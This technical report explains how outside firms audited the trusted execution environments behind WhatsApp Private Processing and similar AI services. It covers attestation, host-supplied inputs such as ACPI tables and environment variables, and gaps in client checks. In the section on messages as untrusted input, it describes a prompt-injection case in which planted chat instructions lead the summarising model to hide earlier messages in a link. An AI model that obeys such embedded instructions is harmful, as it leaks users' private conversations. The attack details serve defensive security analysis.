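# Security audits of trusted execution environments used for AI services

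## What a trusted execution environment promises and what an audit tests

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change. AMD, Intel and other chip makers sell processors with this feature. In the past few years, companies that run AI models have begun using TEEs to process people's private messages, emails and photos in data centres while keeping their own staff from seeing them. Some have hired outside security firms to look for flaws in these systems and let the firms publish their findings.

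Most of the public evidence concerns three services. WhatsApp Private Processing, which Meta announced in April 2025, lets a user ask an AI model to summarise unread messages or suggest wording. It now also runs Incognito Chat, a private mode for talking to Meta's assistant (Help Net Security, *WhatsApp adds Incognito Chat for private Meta AI conversations*, 2026). In September 2026, Meta was reported to be bringing Private Processing to its glasses (Pogorelec, *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses*, 2026). Google Private AI Compute lets a phone use the larger models in Google's data centres. Apple Private Cloud Compute has done the same for Apple devices since 2024. It ran only on Apple's own chips until June 2026, when Apple began extending it to Google Cloud (Help Net Security, *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers*, 2026). Apple's *Expanding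 Private Cloud Compute* lists the hardware there as Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip.

### Why the model has to read plaintext

End-to-end encryption, which WhatsApp uses for ordinary messages, leaves the keys on the phones at either end. The company can deliver messages it cannot read because it only has to forward them. A provider that has to compute on the data needs it unencrypted, unless it uses computationally intensive cryptography. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, from Schneier on Security, makes this point about search and data analysis as well as AI.

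A language model computes on the words of its prompt, so those words must be unencrypted in the memory of the machine running it. If that machine is the user's phone, little changes. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) worry less about AI features that run entirely on the device. Features that need more computing power run on a company's server, and they doubt that using a trusted execution environment (TEE) there solves the privacy problem.

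Two cryptographic techniques could, in theory, make the TEE unnecessary. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data and return an encrypted answer that only the user can decrypt. Multi-party computation splits the job among several independent providers that each see only blinded data, so all of them (or a large share) would have to collude to recover the original. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) rule out both for now in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*. They work for NCC Group, a security consultancy that Google hired to review its service. They write that the best known homomorphic methods are many orders of magnitude too inefficient for AI inference (running a trained model on an input), and that multi-party computation gives a slightly weaker guarantee and is still infeasible in practice. Both techniques have improved and can handle a small job such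 as producing a digital signature, but a modern AI inference takes millions to billions of times more computation.

Some physical machine has to see the data, so whoever designs that machine could build a leak into it. A TEE shifts trust from one company to another, which Schneier on Security describes as separating who runs the chip from who secures it. Meta runs the WhatsApp servers and AMD secures their processors, so Meta's staff would need a flaw in the system or AMD's help to see the data. Google's Private AI Compute is weaker in this respect because Google both designs and runs its AI chips.

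### Confidential virtual machines and the host

Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, last revised in October 2026) takes its definition of a TEE from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body. Under this definition, a TEE prevents unauthorised parties from viewing or altering data while the data are in use, and from altering the code that runs on them. Those parties can include other programs on the machine, its operating system, system administrators, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone with physical access. The hardware does not fully protect against people with physical access. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by Trail of Bits, the other firm that Meta hired to audit the WhatsApp service, notes that AMD's design does not fully cover advanced physical attacks.

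TEEs in these services are usually confidential virtual machines (CVMs). A virtual machine is a complete computer in software, with its own operating system, and one physical server can run many of them. A program called the hypervisor starts them, gives each its share of memory and connects them to disks and networks. In an ordinary cloud, the hypervisor and anyone who controls it can read everything inside the virtual machines. A CVM is a virtual machine that the processor runs as a TEE, closed to the hypervisor. The operator controls the hypervisor and the physical machine, together called the host, so the software in a CVM must treat everything that comes from the host as possibly hostile.

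*Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), NCC Group's report to Meta on WhatsApp's message summaries, describes how AMD's version of the technology, SEV-SNP, isolates a CVM. The processor encrypts the CVM's memory page by page as data leave the chip, using a key that the hypervisor never receives. Inside the processor's caches, data stay unencrypted because the computation happens there. Encryption alone would not stop a hostile hypervisor from moving encrypted pages around or putting old ones back, so AMD added a table that records who owns each page and the address where the CVM expects to find it. The processor blocks any access that does not match the table. The table sits in ordinary memory, so it guards against hostile software but much less well against a person who can tamper with the memory chips. SEV-SNP does not promise availability, so the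 host can still switch the CVM off at any time.

A few pages of the CVM's memory stay unencrypted on purpose. The host provides the CVM's only network connection and disk, so the CVM exchanges data with the outside through shared buffers in these pages. Any data that arrives there has passed through the host, which the design treats as untrusted.

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which the main processor's memory encryption does not cover because they are separate devices. NVIDIA's H100 chip has a confidential computing mode to close this gap. The NVIDIA driver inside the CVM sets up an encrypted channel to the GPU, and the GPU locks debugging interfaces and performance counters that a malicious host could use to spy on it. Before sending any user data, the CVM requests signed evidence of the GPU's firmware and configuration and checks it against reference values from NVIDIA.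 In Meta's set-up, the virtual machine shuts down if they do not match. The user depends on NVIDIA as well as AMD, and Bakos Lang and colleagues note that NVIDIA has not publicly documented in detail how its attestation works.

### Measurement and attestation

Isolation does not show what software is running inside the TEE, and that software could copy every message to an outside server. To identify the software, the processor takes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of what the host loads into the TEE at launch. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and changing a single byte of the data produces a completely different hash.

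On AMD's chips, the measurement covers the firmware, the core of the operating system (the kernel), its start-up instructions and a small initial file system. A chain of checks covers everything else. The initial file system contains the hash of the main one and checks it during start-up, and the main one contains the software that checks the AI application before running it. This way, one short number can represent several gigabytes of code, as long as no check in the chain is missing. Anything the host supplies outside the chain is an unmeasured input, and the measurement is the same whatever that input contains.

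A CVM proves its measurement to a remote client with an attestation report, which the chip signs so that the host cannot forge it. The report contains the measurement, the versions of the chip's firmware and a field that the CVM can fill with any data. AMD's chips sign with the versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK). A security processor on the chip derives this key from the current firmware's version numbers and a secret that AMD fixes into the hardware during manufacture. The key changes with the firmware version, so a client that knows which key belongs to which version can refuse to connect to a chip running old firmware with known vulnerabilities. AMD issues a certificate for each key, so anyone can trace the signature back to AMD.

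### One connection, step by step

To get a summary from a CVM, a phone goes through roughly the following sequence, which Bakos Lang and colleagues describe for WhatsApp and other services follow with variations.

1. Software in the CVM generates a key pair. The private key stays in the CVM's encrypted memory, and the public key is free to travel.
2. The CVM passes a hash of the public key to the security processor and asks for an attestation report. The security processor puts the hash in the report beside the measurement and signs the whole.
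3. When the phone connects, the CVM sends it the public key and the report, packed together in a certificate.
4. The phone checks that the signature leads back to AMD, whose root key the app carries in its own code. It checks that the measurement belongs to a software version on an approved list, and that the hash in the report matches the public key it has just received.
5. If all of this holds, the phone completes the encrypted connection and sends the messages. Only the holder of the private key can decrypt them, and the report ties that key to this CVM running this software.

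Engineers call the result RA-TLS, after remote attestation and TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic. Normally, a browser accepts a server's key because a certificate authority vouches for the name on it, and the user has to assume that the server's administrators run honest software. With RA-TLS, the chip attests to the software directly. The certificate in step 3 carries only the CVM's own signature, which proves nothing, so the client has to rely on the report inside the certificate.

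Suppose an engineer at the operator wants to read the messages. If the engineer adds a line of code that logs them, the measurement changes and the phone finds no match on the approved list. If the engineer tries to intercept the connection with a different key, the attempt fails because that key's hash is not in the report. A forged report fails because it lacks AMD's signature. Each defence works only if the phone's software makes the corresponding check, and the WhatsApp client that the auditors first examined omitted several of these checks.

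The sequence also establishes less about identity than a web certificate does. The phone can verify that it has reached the right software on a genuine chip, but not who owns the chip. An attacker who had compromised any one AMD processor could present it as the real service. WhatsApp partly fills this gap by adding a second layer of encryption to each connection, under a key that belongs to Meta.

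Where several machines share the work, they also attest to one another. In WhatsApp's case, the phone connects to a coordinating CVM called the orchestrator. Before forwarding anything, the orchestrator requires attestation reports from the CVMs that hold the summarising model and the model that screens its output.

### The operator as the adversary

These services must withstand the company's own engineers, whom companies normally treat as defenders against outsiders. Meta's threat model, the document that defines whom a system must withstand, lists three kinds of attacker. "Malicious or compromised insiders" with access to its infrastructure come first, ahead of suppliers and users who target one another. Anderson and colleagues describe a similar aim at Google, where a rogue administrator should get no private data even by abusing hypervisor-level access on any number of internal servers.

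Operators of a normal service edit configuration files, attach network interfaces, read logs and collect the memory of crashed programs for debugging. Under this model, an auditor of a TEE has to treat each of these routine tasks as a possible attack, because the person doing it might be the attacker.

Designs differ in how far they protect users from the operator. Stopping one or several dishonest engineers is much easier than stopping the company acting as a whole. Anderson and colleagues conclude that Google could still expose user data if it decided to as an organisation, which they call unavoidable because Google builds the hardware. For WhatsApp, Bakos Lang and colleagues judge attacks on chosen individuals infeasible, assuming Meta does not collude with Fastly and Cloudflare, the outside companies that relay its traffic and sign its list of approved software. They add that both companies'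 contracts are with Meta, so their main reason not to collude is fear for their reputations. Meta also leaves collusion with its hardware vendors out of scope.

Critics focus on this gap. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, an article on the American Civil Liberties Union's blog, argues that confidential computing in the cloud has weak foundations, especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta. A companion post with the same title recommends that people who want AI in their chats run it on their own devices. The auditors' caveats support much of this criticism when the adversary is the whole company. It applies less to a lone insider, and protection from lone insiders is still much more than people get from an ordinary AI service, where the provider sees every request.

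### What a commissioned audit is

An audit in this field is a review that a system's operator pays a security firm to carry out. The two agree on a scope, which sets out the components the firm will and won't examine. The firm's consultants then spend a fixed amount of time reading source code and design documents, questioning the engineers and sometimes testing a running copy. They write up each weakness as a finding, with a severity rating and a recommended repair. The operator makes repairs, the firm checks them in a "fix review" or "retest", and a report is published in full or in summary.

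Auditors have little time for systems of this size. NCC Group spent 115 person-days on the WhatsApp service in the first half of 2025, drawing on its cryptography, hardware and AI teams and working mostly from source code. It spent 100 person-days on its review for Google, 15 of them preparing the public summary. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), the firm's library page for its WhatsApp review, puts the effort at 12 weeks. Bakos Lang and colleagues say that no such review could be exhaustive even with more time, and that the code they read may differ from the code at launch because Meta was still changing it.

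Scope limits an audit's results as much as time does. NCC Group's WhatsApp review did not cover services from Fastly, Cloudflare, AMD or NVIDIA, though the system's guarantees depend on all four. Its Google review excluded the underlying confidential computing platform. The client can also set the criteria. Bakos Lang and colleagues tested WhatsApp's service against seven security and privacy assurances that Meta had written. A finding is therefore good evidence that a weakness existed, but a lack of findings about a component may only mean that nobody examined it.

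NCC Group's ratings run from Critical, for an immediate and easily accessible threat of total compromise, down to Informational, for findings that pose no immediate threat. Each rating combines the damage a weakness could do with how hard it is to exploit, and the firm describes its scale as more relative than absolute.

A minor finding from the WhatsApp report shows the usual audit process. In step 2 of the connection above, the CVM hashed a text version of its public key. Small differences in the text, such as line endings, leave the key unchanged but alter the hash, so a phone with slightly different software could have rejected a genuine server. The reviewers rated this Informational because a user would lose the feature but no data would leak. They recommended hashing the raw binary form of the key instead. Meta made the change, and the reviewers marked the finding as fixed in the retest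 on 10 April 2025.

An operator may also accept the risk of a finding, which means acknowledging the weakness but leaving it in place, usually with a written reason. Of NCC Group's 21 findings on WhatsApp, Meta fixed 16 and accepted the risk of four. The remaining finding, rated low risk, stayed open pending planned development. Trail of Bits recorded 28 findings, eight of them high severity. It reports that Meta had resolved 16 fully and four in part by launch, and that the eight Meta chose to leave were all of low or informational severity.

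## WhatsApp: untrusted inputs that reached the enclave

Attestation shows which software a CVM loaded at launch, but not what that software reads afterwards. When Trail of Bits and NCC Group examined WhatsApp Private Processing in early 2025, they found several ways for the host to give the CVM a file, a table or a device that could change what ran inside it. The phone would still have received a valid attestation report. Meta fixed almost all of these weaknesses.

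### The system the auditors examined

At the time, the service only summarised messages. Bakos Lang and colleagues follow one batch through it. The user taps a button to summarise, for example, the unread messages in a group, and the app sends only those messages. The reviewers read the code of the Android and iPhone apps and confirmed that Meta can't start the process itself.

The app first needs a token from Meta's Anonymous Credential Service, which limits how often each person can use the feature. Meta signs the token without seeing its final form, so it can later confirm that the token is valid but can't tell whose it is. The app collects tokens in advance because otherwise someone at Meta could guess who sent a request by checking who had just fetched a token.

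The batch contains a random identifier, the phone's country setting and the messages from oldest to newest. Each message comes with the sender's display name and a code for the message type. Photos, videos and voice recordings stay on the phone, but the Android app included their captions. Bakos Lang and colleagues suggested that the app could disguise the senders' identities as an extra precaution.

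The encrypted batch goes first to Fastly's relay. Fastly can see the user's network address but can't read the batch. It passes the batch to a gateway at Meta without the address, so Meta doesn't learn where it came from. The gateway removes one layer of encryption but can't decrypt the RA-TLS connection underneath, which runs between the phone and the orchestrator CVM. A routing program on the host passes the data to the orchestrator, the first machine that can read the messages.

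The orchestrator sends the messages to a second CVM, which holds the summarising model. This was the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an openly available Meta model. A third CVM holds an "output guard", a private Meta model that checks whether the summary meets the company's standards. Each model runs on its own NVIDIA H100 graphics chip. The summary then returns to the phone by the same route.

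Cloudflare signs the measurement of each approved software version and publishes it in a log. The phone requires Cloudflare's signature for the orchestrator, and the orchestrator requires it for the two model CVMs.

Trail of Bits had access to the source code and to running machines. Its consultants started the CVMs with modified versions of the hypervisor, the start-up file system and the disk that the host supplies. A dishonest engineer could do roughly the same.

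### What the measurement leaves out

A hypervisor can't read a CVM's memory, but it still has a lot of power over the CVM. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, the hypervisor can pause and resume the CVM, interrupt it, choose which physical memory it uses and control the devices it appears to be connected to.

A CVM needs data from the host, including its network address, the certificates to present and what hardware it has. These details differ between machines and change over time, so it is convenient to leave them out of the fixed software image, but doing so makes them unmeasured inputs.

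In an attack through an unmeasured input, the host first loads the genuine software, so the measurement matches the approved list. During start-up, the software reads something from the host that causes it to run code the attacker chose. That code runs in the same enclave as the private key tied to the attestation report. Everything in the report is true, so the phone has no reason to refuse the connection.

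In *What we learned about TEE security*, Trail of Bits says that to prevent this, all data a TEE loads must either be part of the measured start-up or be treated as potentially hostile. Meta used both approaches in its repairs, and in some cases it removed the input.

### Settings on the host's disk

During start-up, each CVM opened a small disk image from the host and copied certain files from it, including certificates, network settings and the signed proof that Cloudflare had logged the software. One file contained environment variables, named settings that Linux passes to a program when it starts.

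Meta used this file for ordinary details such as the machine's address and port number. Some variable names have a special meaning in Linux, and one makes a program load extra code before its own. The CVM accepted any variable in the file, and the measurement did not cover the disk. An engineer with access to the host could have used the file to run code inside the CVM with full administrator rights, for example to copy users' messages into the logs.

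Trail of Bits rated this weakness (finding 13) high severity. It recommended a script that would extract only the expected values from the file. In the longer term, it advised Meta to stop passing outside data through environment variables. Meta now allows only a fixed set of variable names. Each value can have at most 50 characters, which must be letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes.

Bakos Lang and colleagues at NCC Group examined the same file and found that the host could change the addresses and port numbers the file was meant to contain without attestation revealing the change. They rated this problem as low risk. Trail of Bits probably rated its finding differently because it considered a setting that nobody expected in the file, rather than a wrong value in an expected one.

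NCC Group's consultants wanted attestation to cover the CVM's whole configuration. Meta didn't do this because the settings describe its internal network and can change quickly. Instead, the CVM requests and checks the settings early in start-up, and the other start-up programs wait until it has finished. The host can still choose the settings but can no longer use them to run code.

The script that copied files from the disk was also too permissive (finding 14). One entry in its list of allowed files was a pattern that matched any file with the right ending in the folder for transparency proofs. The script separated file names with line breaks, but Linux allows a line break inside a name, so the script could read one file as two and put the second in a place that the list didn't allow. It also followed links, so it might have copied a private key to a place where it could end up in the logs.

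Trail of Bits rated this weakness as informational because a misplaced file could only land in the top folder of the file system, where it did no immediate harm. A slightly broader pattern would have let the host replace core system programs. The weakness was also one step in the environment-variable attack, which was rated high severity. In the auditors' scenario, the pattern let the attacker's code enter the CVM disguised as a transparency proof.

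Meta removed the patterns from the list. The script now copies the files to a temporary folder first, ignores unsafe links and separates names with a character that can't appear in them.

### Hardware descriptions that contain programs

When a computer starts, its firmware gives the operating system ACPI tables, which describe the hardware and how to operate it. Some of these tables contain small programs in a language called AML, and the kernel runs them while it sets up the devices. On an ordinary computer this is reasonable, because whoever controls the firmware already controls the machine.

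In a CVM, the tables come from the host. Corgea's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution*, a security advisory about a different product, describes their route from the hypervisor to the CVM's firmware and then to the Linux kernel. AMD's launch measurement covers the CVM's initial memory, which doesn't include the tables. An AML program can read and write memory, and memory encryption doesn't prevent this because the program runs inside the CVM, where the processor decrypts memory for it as it does for any other program.

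Trail of Bits confirmed the problem on a CVM (finding 17). Its consultants supplied a table describing a nonexistent device, and after start-up a harmless marker value they had chosen appeared in the CVM's memory. A real attacker could have extracted messages or encryption keys, and the auditors rated the weakness high severity.

AMD advised using a virtual Trusted Platform Module, a software version of a security chip that records a hash of everything that loads during start-up. Meta instead solved the problem by replacing the CVM's boot software with software based on Stage0, from the open-source Project Oak. A hash of the expected table is now part of the launch measurement, and the new software checks the host's table against it. The hash therefore also appears in Cloudflare's public log. The auditors recommended that Meta publish the table and the command that generates it, since outsiders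 can't work out the table's contents from the hash alone.

The attack was new at the time of the audit. Its discoverers had presented it shortly before, in the Black Hat talk *AML Injection Attacks on Confidential VMs* (2024). *BadAML* (Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues, 2025) then demonstrated it on CVMs running Linux and Windows. In their slides, Takekoshi and colleagues note that earlier attacks on CVMs depended on a particular processor or operating system. This weakness is unusually widespread because Linux and Windows both use the ACPI standard.

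Other products had the same flaw. In March 2026, the developers of Contrast, a tool for confidential computing, disclosed that a malicious host could use ACPI tables to run any code in their CVMs. Positive Technologies lists the severity as 8.4 out of 10 (*PT-2026-29914*, 2026). The disclosure came more than a year after the conference talk and about seven months after the WhatsApp audit reports. Trail of Bits had warned that other TEE services were likely to repeat the mistakes it found at WhatsApp.

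Takekoshi and colleagues propose another defence, AML sandboxing, which doesn't require measuring the tables. It lets the programs in the tables reach only memory that is safe to expose. They tested it on 18 CVM instances from commercial clouds and report that it was effective. In *ACPI* (2026), Privasys proposed a similar change to the Linux kernel. Before an AML program reads or writes memory, the kernel would check whether the page is encrypted and refuse access if so.

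The tables vary with the amount of memory, the number of processors and the attached devices, so an operator that measures them needs a new approved value for each configuration. Sandboxing avoids this work, but the host can still supply any table, so the protection depends on the sandbox having no gaps. Meta's method lets outsiders check more, because any change to the table appears in a public record.

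### Ports, network cards and interrupts

Many PCs and servers exchange data with some of their devices through numbered channels called I/O ports. When a CVM reads from a port, the hypervisor can supply the value. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's CVMs had open ports for a keyboard, timers, a serial console and other devices, most of which a summarising service doesn't need (finding 22, medium severity). Each open port lets the host send data to a driver, and a driver written for trusted hardware may not check that data carefully.

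One of these ports belonged to the hypervisor's configuration channel, which also delivers the ACPI tables. The auditors wrote a program that used this channel to put host-supplied data into the CVM's memory. They ran it inside the CVM to imitate the hypervisor's part, and noted that a real attack would require changes to the hypervisor. Their demonstration is therefore weaker evidence than the ACPI table test, where the host supplied the table and the CVM did the rest by itself.

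The serial console worried them less. The production version had no automatic login there and didn't print its start-up log to the console.

Trail of Bits advised Meta to build the start-up instructions and the initial file system into the kernel so the CVM wouldn't have to fetch them from the host. It also pointed to a version of Linux for Intel's TEEs that allows only ports on a fixed list. Meta adopted such a list, which blocks the serial port except in debug mode.

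NCC Group found a similar problem with network cards. A WhatsApp CVM is designed to have no ordinary network connection. All its traffic goes through a special channel to the host, and the programs inside listen only on the CVM's internal address. But the CVM detected and switched on a network card that the hypervisor offered. Although the card had no IP address, it had sent about 67,000 packets and received none in the test output. This shows that a way out of the CVM existed, but it doesn't mean that user data leaked. The host could also have used the card to attack the card's driver inside the CVM.

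The reviewers rated the problem medium risk and named it among their three most notable findings. Meta added rules that stop the CVM from creating such network devices. NCC Group had also recommended blocking other unexpected devices, such as USB devices, but its note on the fix mentions only the network cards.

Interrupts are harder to deal with because they can arrive after launch, so the launch measurement can't cover them. An interrupt is a signal that makes the processor stop its current work and run code called a handler. The hypervisor can send interrupts to a running CVM, and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes two attacks, Heckler and WeSee, that use them to corrupt a CVM through the handlers in its kernel. The only option is to treat interrupts as hostile, by writing the handlers defensively or blocking the signals.

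Some recent host attacks exploit the processor itself, so checking inputs carefully wouldn't stop them. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues alter a CVM's data through a flaw in AMD's chips. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the flaw affects five generations of those chips. Tom's Hardware reports another AMD flaw, disclosed in April 2026, that let a malicious host forge attestation reports.

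### Limiting the damage

Since some hostile inputs may get through, it matters how much an attacker can do with a small foothold. Bakos Lang and colleagues compared the CVM's Linux kernel settings with those recommended by the Kernel Self-Protection Project, which works to make Linux harder to attack, and found that dozens differed.

Some of the missing settings randomise the kernel's memory layout so that an attacker can't predict it. Others erase memory before reuse or block kernel modules without a valid signature. The kernel also had features that a summarising service doesn't need, such as support for old 32-bit programs and a way for ordinary programs to read physical memory directly.

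None of this is a vulnerability in itself, and the reviewers rated the finding as low risk. The settings make other flaws harder to exploit, whether the attacker comes through the hypervisor or a compromised application. Meta applied all the recommendations except those that would have slowed the system substantially and added little security against the attackers it had in mind.

A separate low-risk finding was that the main service ran with administrator rights, so anyone who took it over would have had full control of its environment. Meta put the service in a container, a restricted area inside the CVM, and NCC Group accepted this instead of requiring a less powerful account.

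Meta did less about the software libraries on the machine with the summarising model. Many lacked standard protections, such as the hidden values that reveal when a program has written past the end of a memory buffer. These libraries process user data before it goes to the graphics chip, so a flaw in one could have helped an attacker take over the CVM. Meta switched to a ready-made version of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, and accepted the remaining risk. It argued that the container would limit the damage from any flaw in vLLM.

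The model CVMs also have to reject malformed requests safely, because they prove their identity to the orchestrator but don't check that the orchestrator is genuine. As Bakos Lang and colleagues explain, an attacker inside Meta could temporarily replace the orchestrator, try to break into a model CVM and then put the real orchestrator back. If the break-in succeeded, the real orchestrator would send users' messages to a compromised machine. This attack is harder because the model CVM keeps nothing from one request to the next.

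### Model files that can run code

A measured input can be dangerous too. Trail of Bits found that the CVMs loaded their models from Python "pickle" files (finding 15), which can contain hidden code that runs when a program opens them.

Meta recorded hashes of the model files in the transparency log, and the CVMs checked the files against them. At first, the service started even if this check failed, a flaw that Meta later fixed. A working check proves only that the file is the one Meta logged. Someone has to inspect the file to find out whether it is safe, and Meta shows its model files only to security firms that have signed a confidentiality agreement. Trail of Bits pointed out that attackers can disguise code in model files and make it run only under certain conditions, so it is harder to spot than in ordinary source code. A dishonest engineer could have hidden code in a logged and approved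 model to copy users' messages elsewhere.

The auditors rated the weakness as informational and considered it difficult to exploit. They recommended a restricted loading mode as a quick fix and a safer file format in the longer term. When Meta moved to vLLM, it stopped using the old loading code, and vLLM did not support loading models from pickle files at the time. According to NCC Group's retest, the models now use safetensors, a format that stores only data.

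### Messages as untrusted input

The messages are the one input that a TEE can't filter. They arrive from the user's phone over an attested connection, but other people wrote most of them. A language model receives its instructions and the messages as a single block of text, so a sentence in a message can act as an instruction. Attacks that exploit this are called prompt injection.

Bakos Lang and colleagues write that every language model at the time was vulnerable to prompt injection. They treat safety training and filters, such as the output guard, as extra layers of defence that can fail. In their view, a service has to be built so that a manipulated model can't do much harm.

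They didn't consider prompt injection a serious risk to WhatsApp's summaries. The model had no access to sensitive functions, so the worst it could do was produce a wrong summary. An attacker would also have to post the malicious instructions in the chat, where everyone could see them, and someone who can post in a chat can usually already read it.

The reviewers found one exception, in which someone who joins a WhatsApp group late could obtain earlier messages they can't normally see. Those messages can end up in the same summary as the newcomer's. The newcomer could post instructions telling the model to add a link to the summary, with parts of the earlier conversation hidden in the address. If another member tapped the link, the newcomer's server would receive the text. The reviewers rated the potential damage as high but the overall risk as low because the attack would be difficult to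 carry out. They recommended displaying summaries only as plain text. On 22 April 2025, they confirmed that Meta had turned off link detection in summaries on Android and iPhone, so links in summaries can no longer be tapped.

This exception shows that the model's lack of access to sensitive functions wasn't enough by itself. The leak depended on how the app displayed the summary, which happens outside the TEE and isn't covered by attestation.

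NCC Group also considered whether Meta could plant instructions by adding text before or after the user's messages. With such text, an insider could make the model behave differently whenever a certain word appeared. The reviewers ruled this out because attestation covers the software that assembles the prompt. Their reasoning is sound only if nothing unmeasured can change that software while it runs, and before the repairs, both the settings file and the ACPI tables could do so.

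The reviewers' reassurance applies to a service that reads only text. They warned that if it later accepted images, even an attacker outside the target chat could hide instructions in a picture and rely on unsuspecting users to forward it there. The review doesn't cover later features such as Incognito Chat, and the risk in each depends on what the model can read and is allowed to do.

### Testing with hostile inputs

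Trail of Bits thinks negative testing, which checks that a system refuses to work when something is wrong, could have caught many of the problems it found at WhatsApp.

A test could start the CVM with an unknown variable in the settings file, an extra network card or an altered ACPI table, and pass only if the CVM rejected the change. The early 2025 version would have failed all of these tests, as well as one with an altered model file. Trail of Bits recommended that Meta add tests that alter each type of logged file and confirm that either the CVM refuses to start or the phone refuses to connect.

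Engineers can only write tests for inputs they have thought of, and few would have written one for malicious ACPI tables before the 2024 conference talk. Trail of Bits therefore also suggested searching for inputs systematically with Smatch, a free tool that analyses source code without running it. Smatch can list the places where the Linux kernel uses data from the host.

When the auditors tried this on the WhatsApp kernel, some of the warnings concerned a driver for a specialised hardware switch. The CVM didn't appear to need the driver, but a malicious hypervisor could have presented a fake switch and attacked the driver's code. The auditors recommended disabling the driver and listing the few devices the CVM uses, so that the kernel could refuse all others.

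## WhatsApp: which attestation checks were missing

Closing the host's routes into a CVM helps users only if their phones connect to that CVM and to nothing else. The WhatsApp app checks the attestation report to confirm this, and the orchestrator makes the same kind of check when it connects to the model CVMs. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, the full report on the Trail of Bits audit, describe five places where these checks were missing or incomplete in February 2025. They rated four of the five high severity, accounting for half of the audit's high-severity findings.

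### What a client has to verify

The certificate that a phone receives from the server contains both the attestation report and a second certificate, in which AMD vouches for the chip key that signed the report. Before sending any messages, the phone should verify that:

1. The chip key's certificate leads back to AMD. The root key that the app carries must have signed an intermediate certificate, and the intermediate key must have signed the certificate for this chip's key, the VCEK.
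2. The VCEK signed the attestation report.
3. The firmware is recent enough. The version numbers in AMD's certificate must meet the app's minimum, and the numbers in the report must match them.
4. The chip belongs to the service. Its hardware ID, which is also in AMD's certificate, must be one that the operator has registered.
5. The guest policy is strict. This is a set of conditions under which the processor will run the CVM, for example that nobody can debug it from outside. The report includes the policy.
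6. The measurement matches an approved software version, and the proof of approval is recent.
7. The report contains a hash of the public key that the server is using, so the encrypted connection ends inside the CVM.
8. The report contains a random number that the phone has just sent, so nobody can reuse an old report.

The audited app verified the certificate chain, the signature, the measurement and the server's public key. It compared the patch level in the report with a minimum but ignored the patch level in AMD's certificate, and it checked only part of the guest policy. It did not check who owned the chip or look for a fresh value.

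Bakos Lang and colleagues at NCC Group found that WhatsApp's check of the chip's certificate was incomplete. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) sets out what these certificates must contain, including the name on them and the type of key, an elliptic-curve key on the P-384 curve. The app accepted a key on any curve, ignored the name, and did not compare the hardware ID in the certificate with the one in the attestation report.

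The reviewers rated the weakness low risk and left its impact undetermined because a forger would still have needed AMD's signature. They wanted the extra checks in case AMD made a mistake or changed how it issues certificates. Meta had added all three checks by 10 April 2025.

### How a chip gets its signing key

Each chip derives its VCEK from a secret called the seed, which AMD stores in write-once fuses. When the chip powers on, its security processor starts from code built into the hardware. It then loads its own firmware from an outside memory chip and checks AMD's signature on it. It does the same for any microcode updates, which patch the main processor cores. The version numbers of everything it has loaded are also used to derive the VCEK.

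AMD's Milan and Genoa server chips have four such numbers, called security patch levels, one each for the bootloader, the microcode and two other pieces of firmware. The newer Turin generation adds a fifth. AMD has not published the exact derivation, but according to Bakos Lang and colleagues, researchers reverse-engineered it in 2021.

The derivation uses hashing, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, so firmware at one patch level can compute the keys for lower levels but not for higher ones. Attackers who take over old firmware therefore get the old key but cannot work out the new one.

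AMD keeps a copy of every seed, so it can compute the same key and issue a certificate for it. Its online service makes each certificate on request, given a chip's hardware ID and a set of version numbers. Operators can request certificates for patch levels that AMD has not released yet, so that they can install an update as soon as it comes out. The evidence that a chip has reached a patch level is therefore a signature from the matching private key, not the certificate for that level.

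### The patch level came from the wrong place

Patch levels matter because AMD's firmware has had serious flaws. One, rated 7.2 out of 10, let an attacker forge the signature on a microcode update. Researchers at Google reported it, and firmware updates fix it (AMD, 2025). According to Bakos Lang and colleagues, a client can still use the VCEK to rule out a chip with this flaw by requiring a key for the repaired microcode level. This works because the forgery affected only updates that the main cores load while running, and only updates that the security processor loads before start-up count towards the key.

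WhatsApp's app enforced a minimum patch level, but it read the level from a part of the attestation report that the firmware fills in (finding 8). An attacker who controls the firmware can therefore report any patch level.

Suppose a chip had only one version number. In this invented example, firmware 5 has a flaw that lets an attacker replace it with altered firmware, firmware 8 fixes the flaw, and the app rejects any version below 8.

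| Situation | Level in the report | Level in AMD's certificate | Does the signature fit the certificate? | App before the repair | App after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated chip | 8 | 8 | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| Old chip, honest report | 5 | 5 | Yes | Refuses | Refuses |
| Old chip, altered firmware | 8 | 5 | Yes | Accepts | Refuses |
| Old chip, altered firmware, certificate for level 8 | 8 | 8 | No | Refuses | Refuses |

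In the third row, the altered firmware can sign only with the level 5 key, and AMD's certificate for that key includes the level. The attacker can change the report but not the certificate. In the fourth row, the attacker gets the same chip's level 8 certificate from AMD, but it contains a different public key, so the signature fails verification.

*AMD Key Distribution Service*, a wiki page of the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, describes the numbers in the certificate as effectively the reference values for checking a report. Meta's fix follows this approach. The app now requires all four numbers in the report to match the certificate exactly, and so do the CVMs when they connect to one another.

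The minimum is part of the app's code. Discussing a different fix, Bakos Lang and colleagues note that a change to the app can take up to three months to reach users' phones. Some phones may therefore keep accepting the vulnerable level for weeks after AMD fixes a new flaw.

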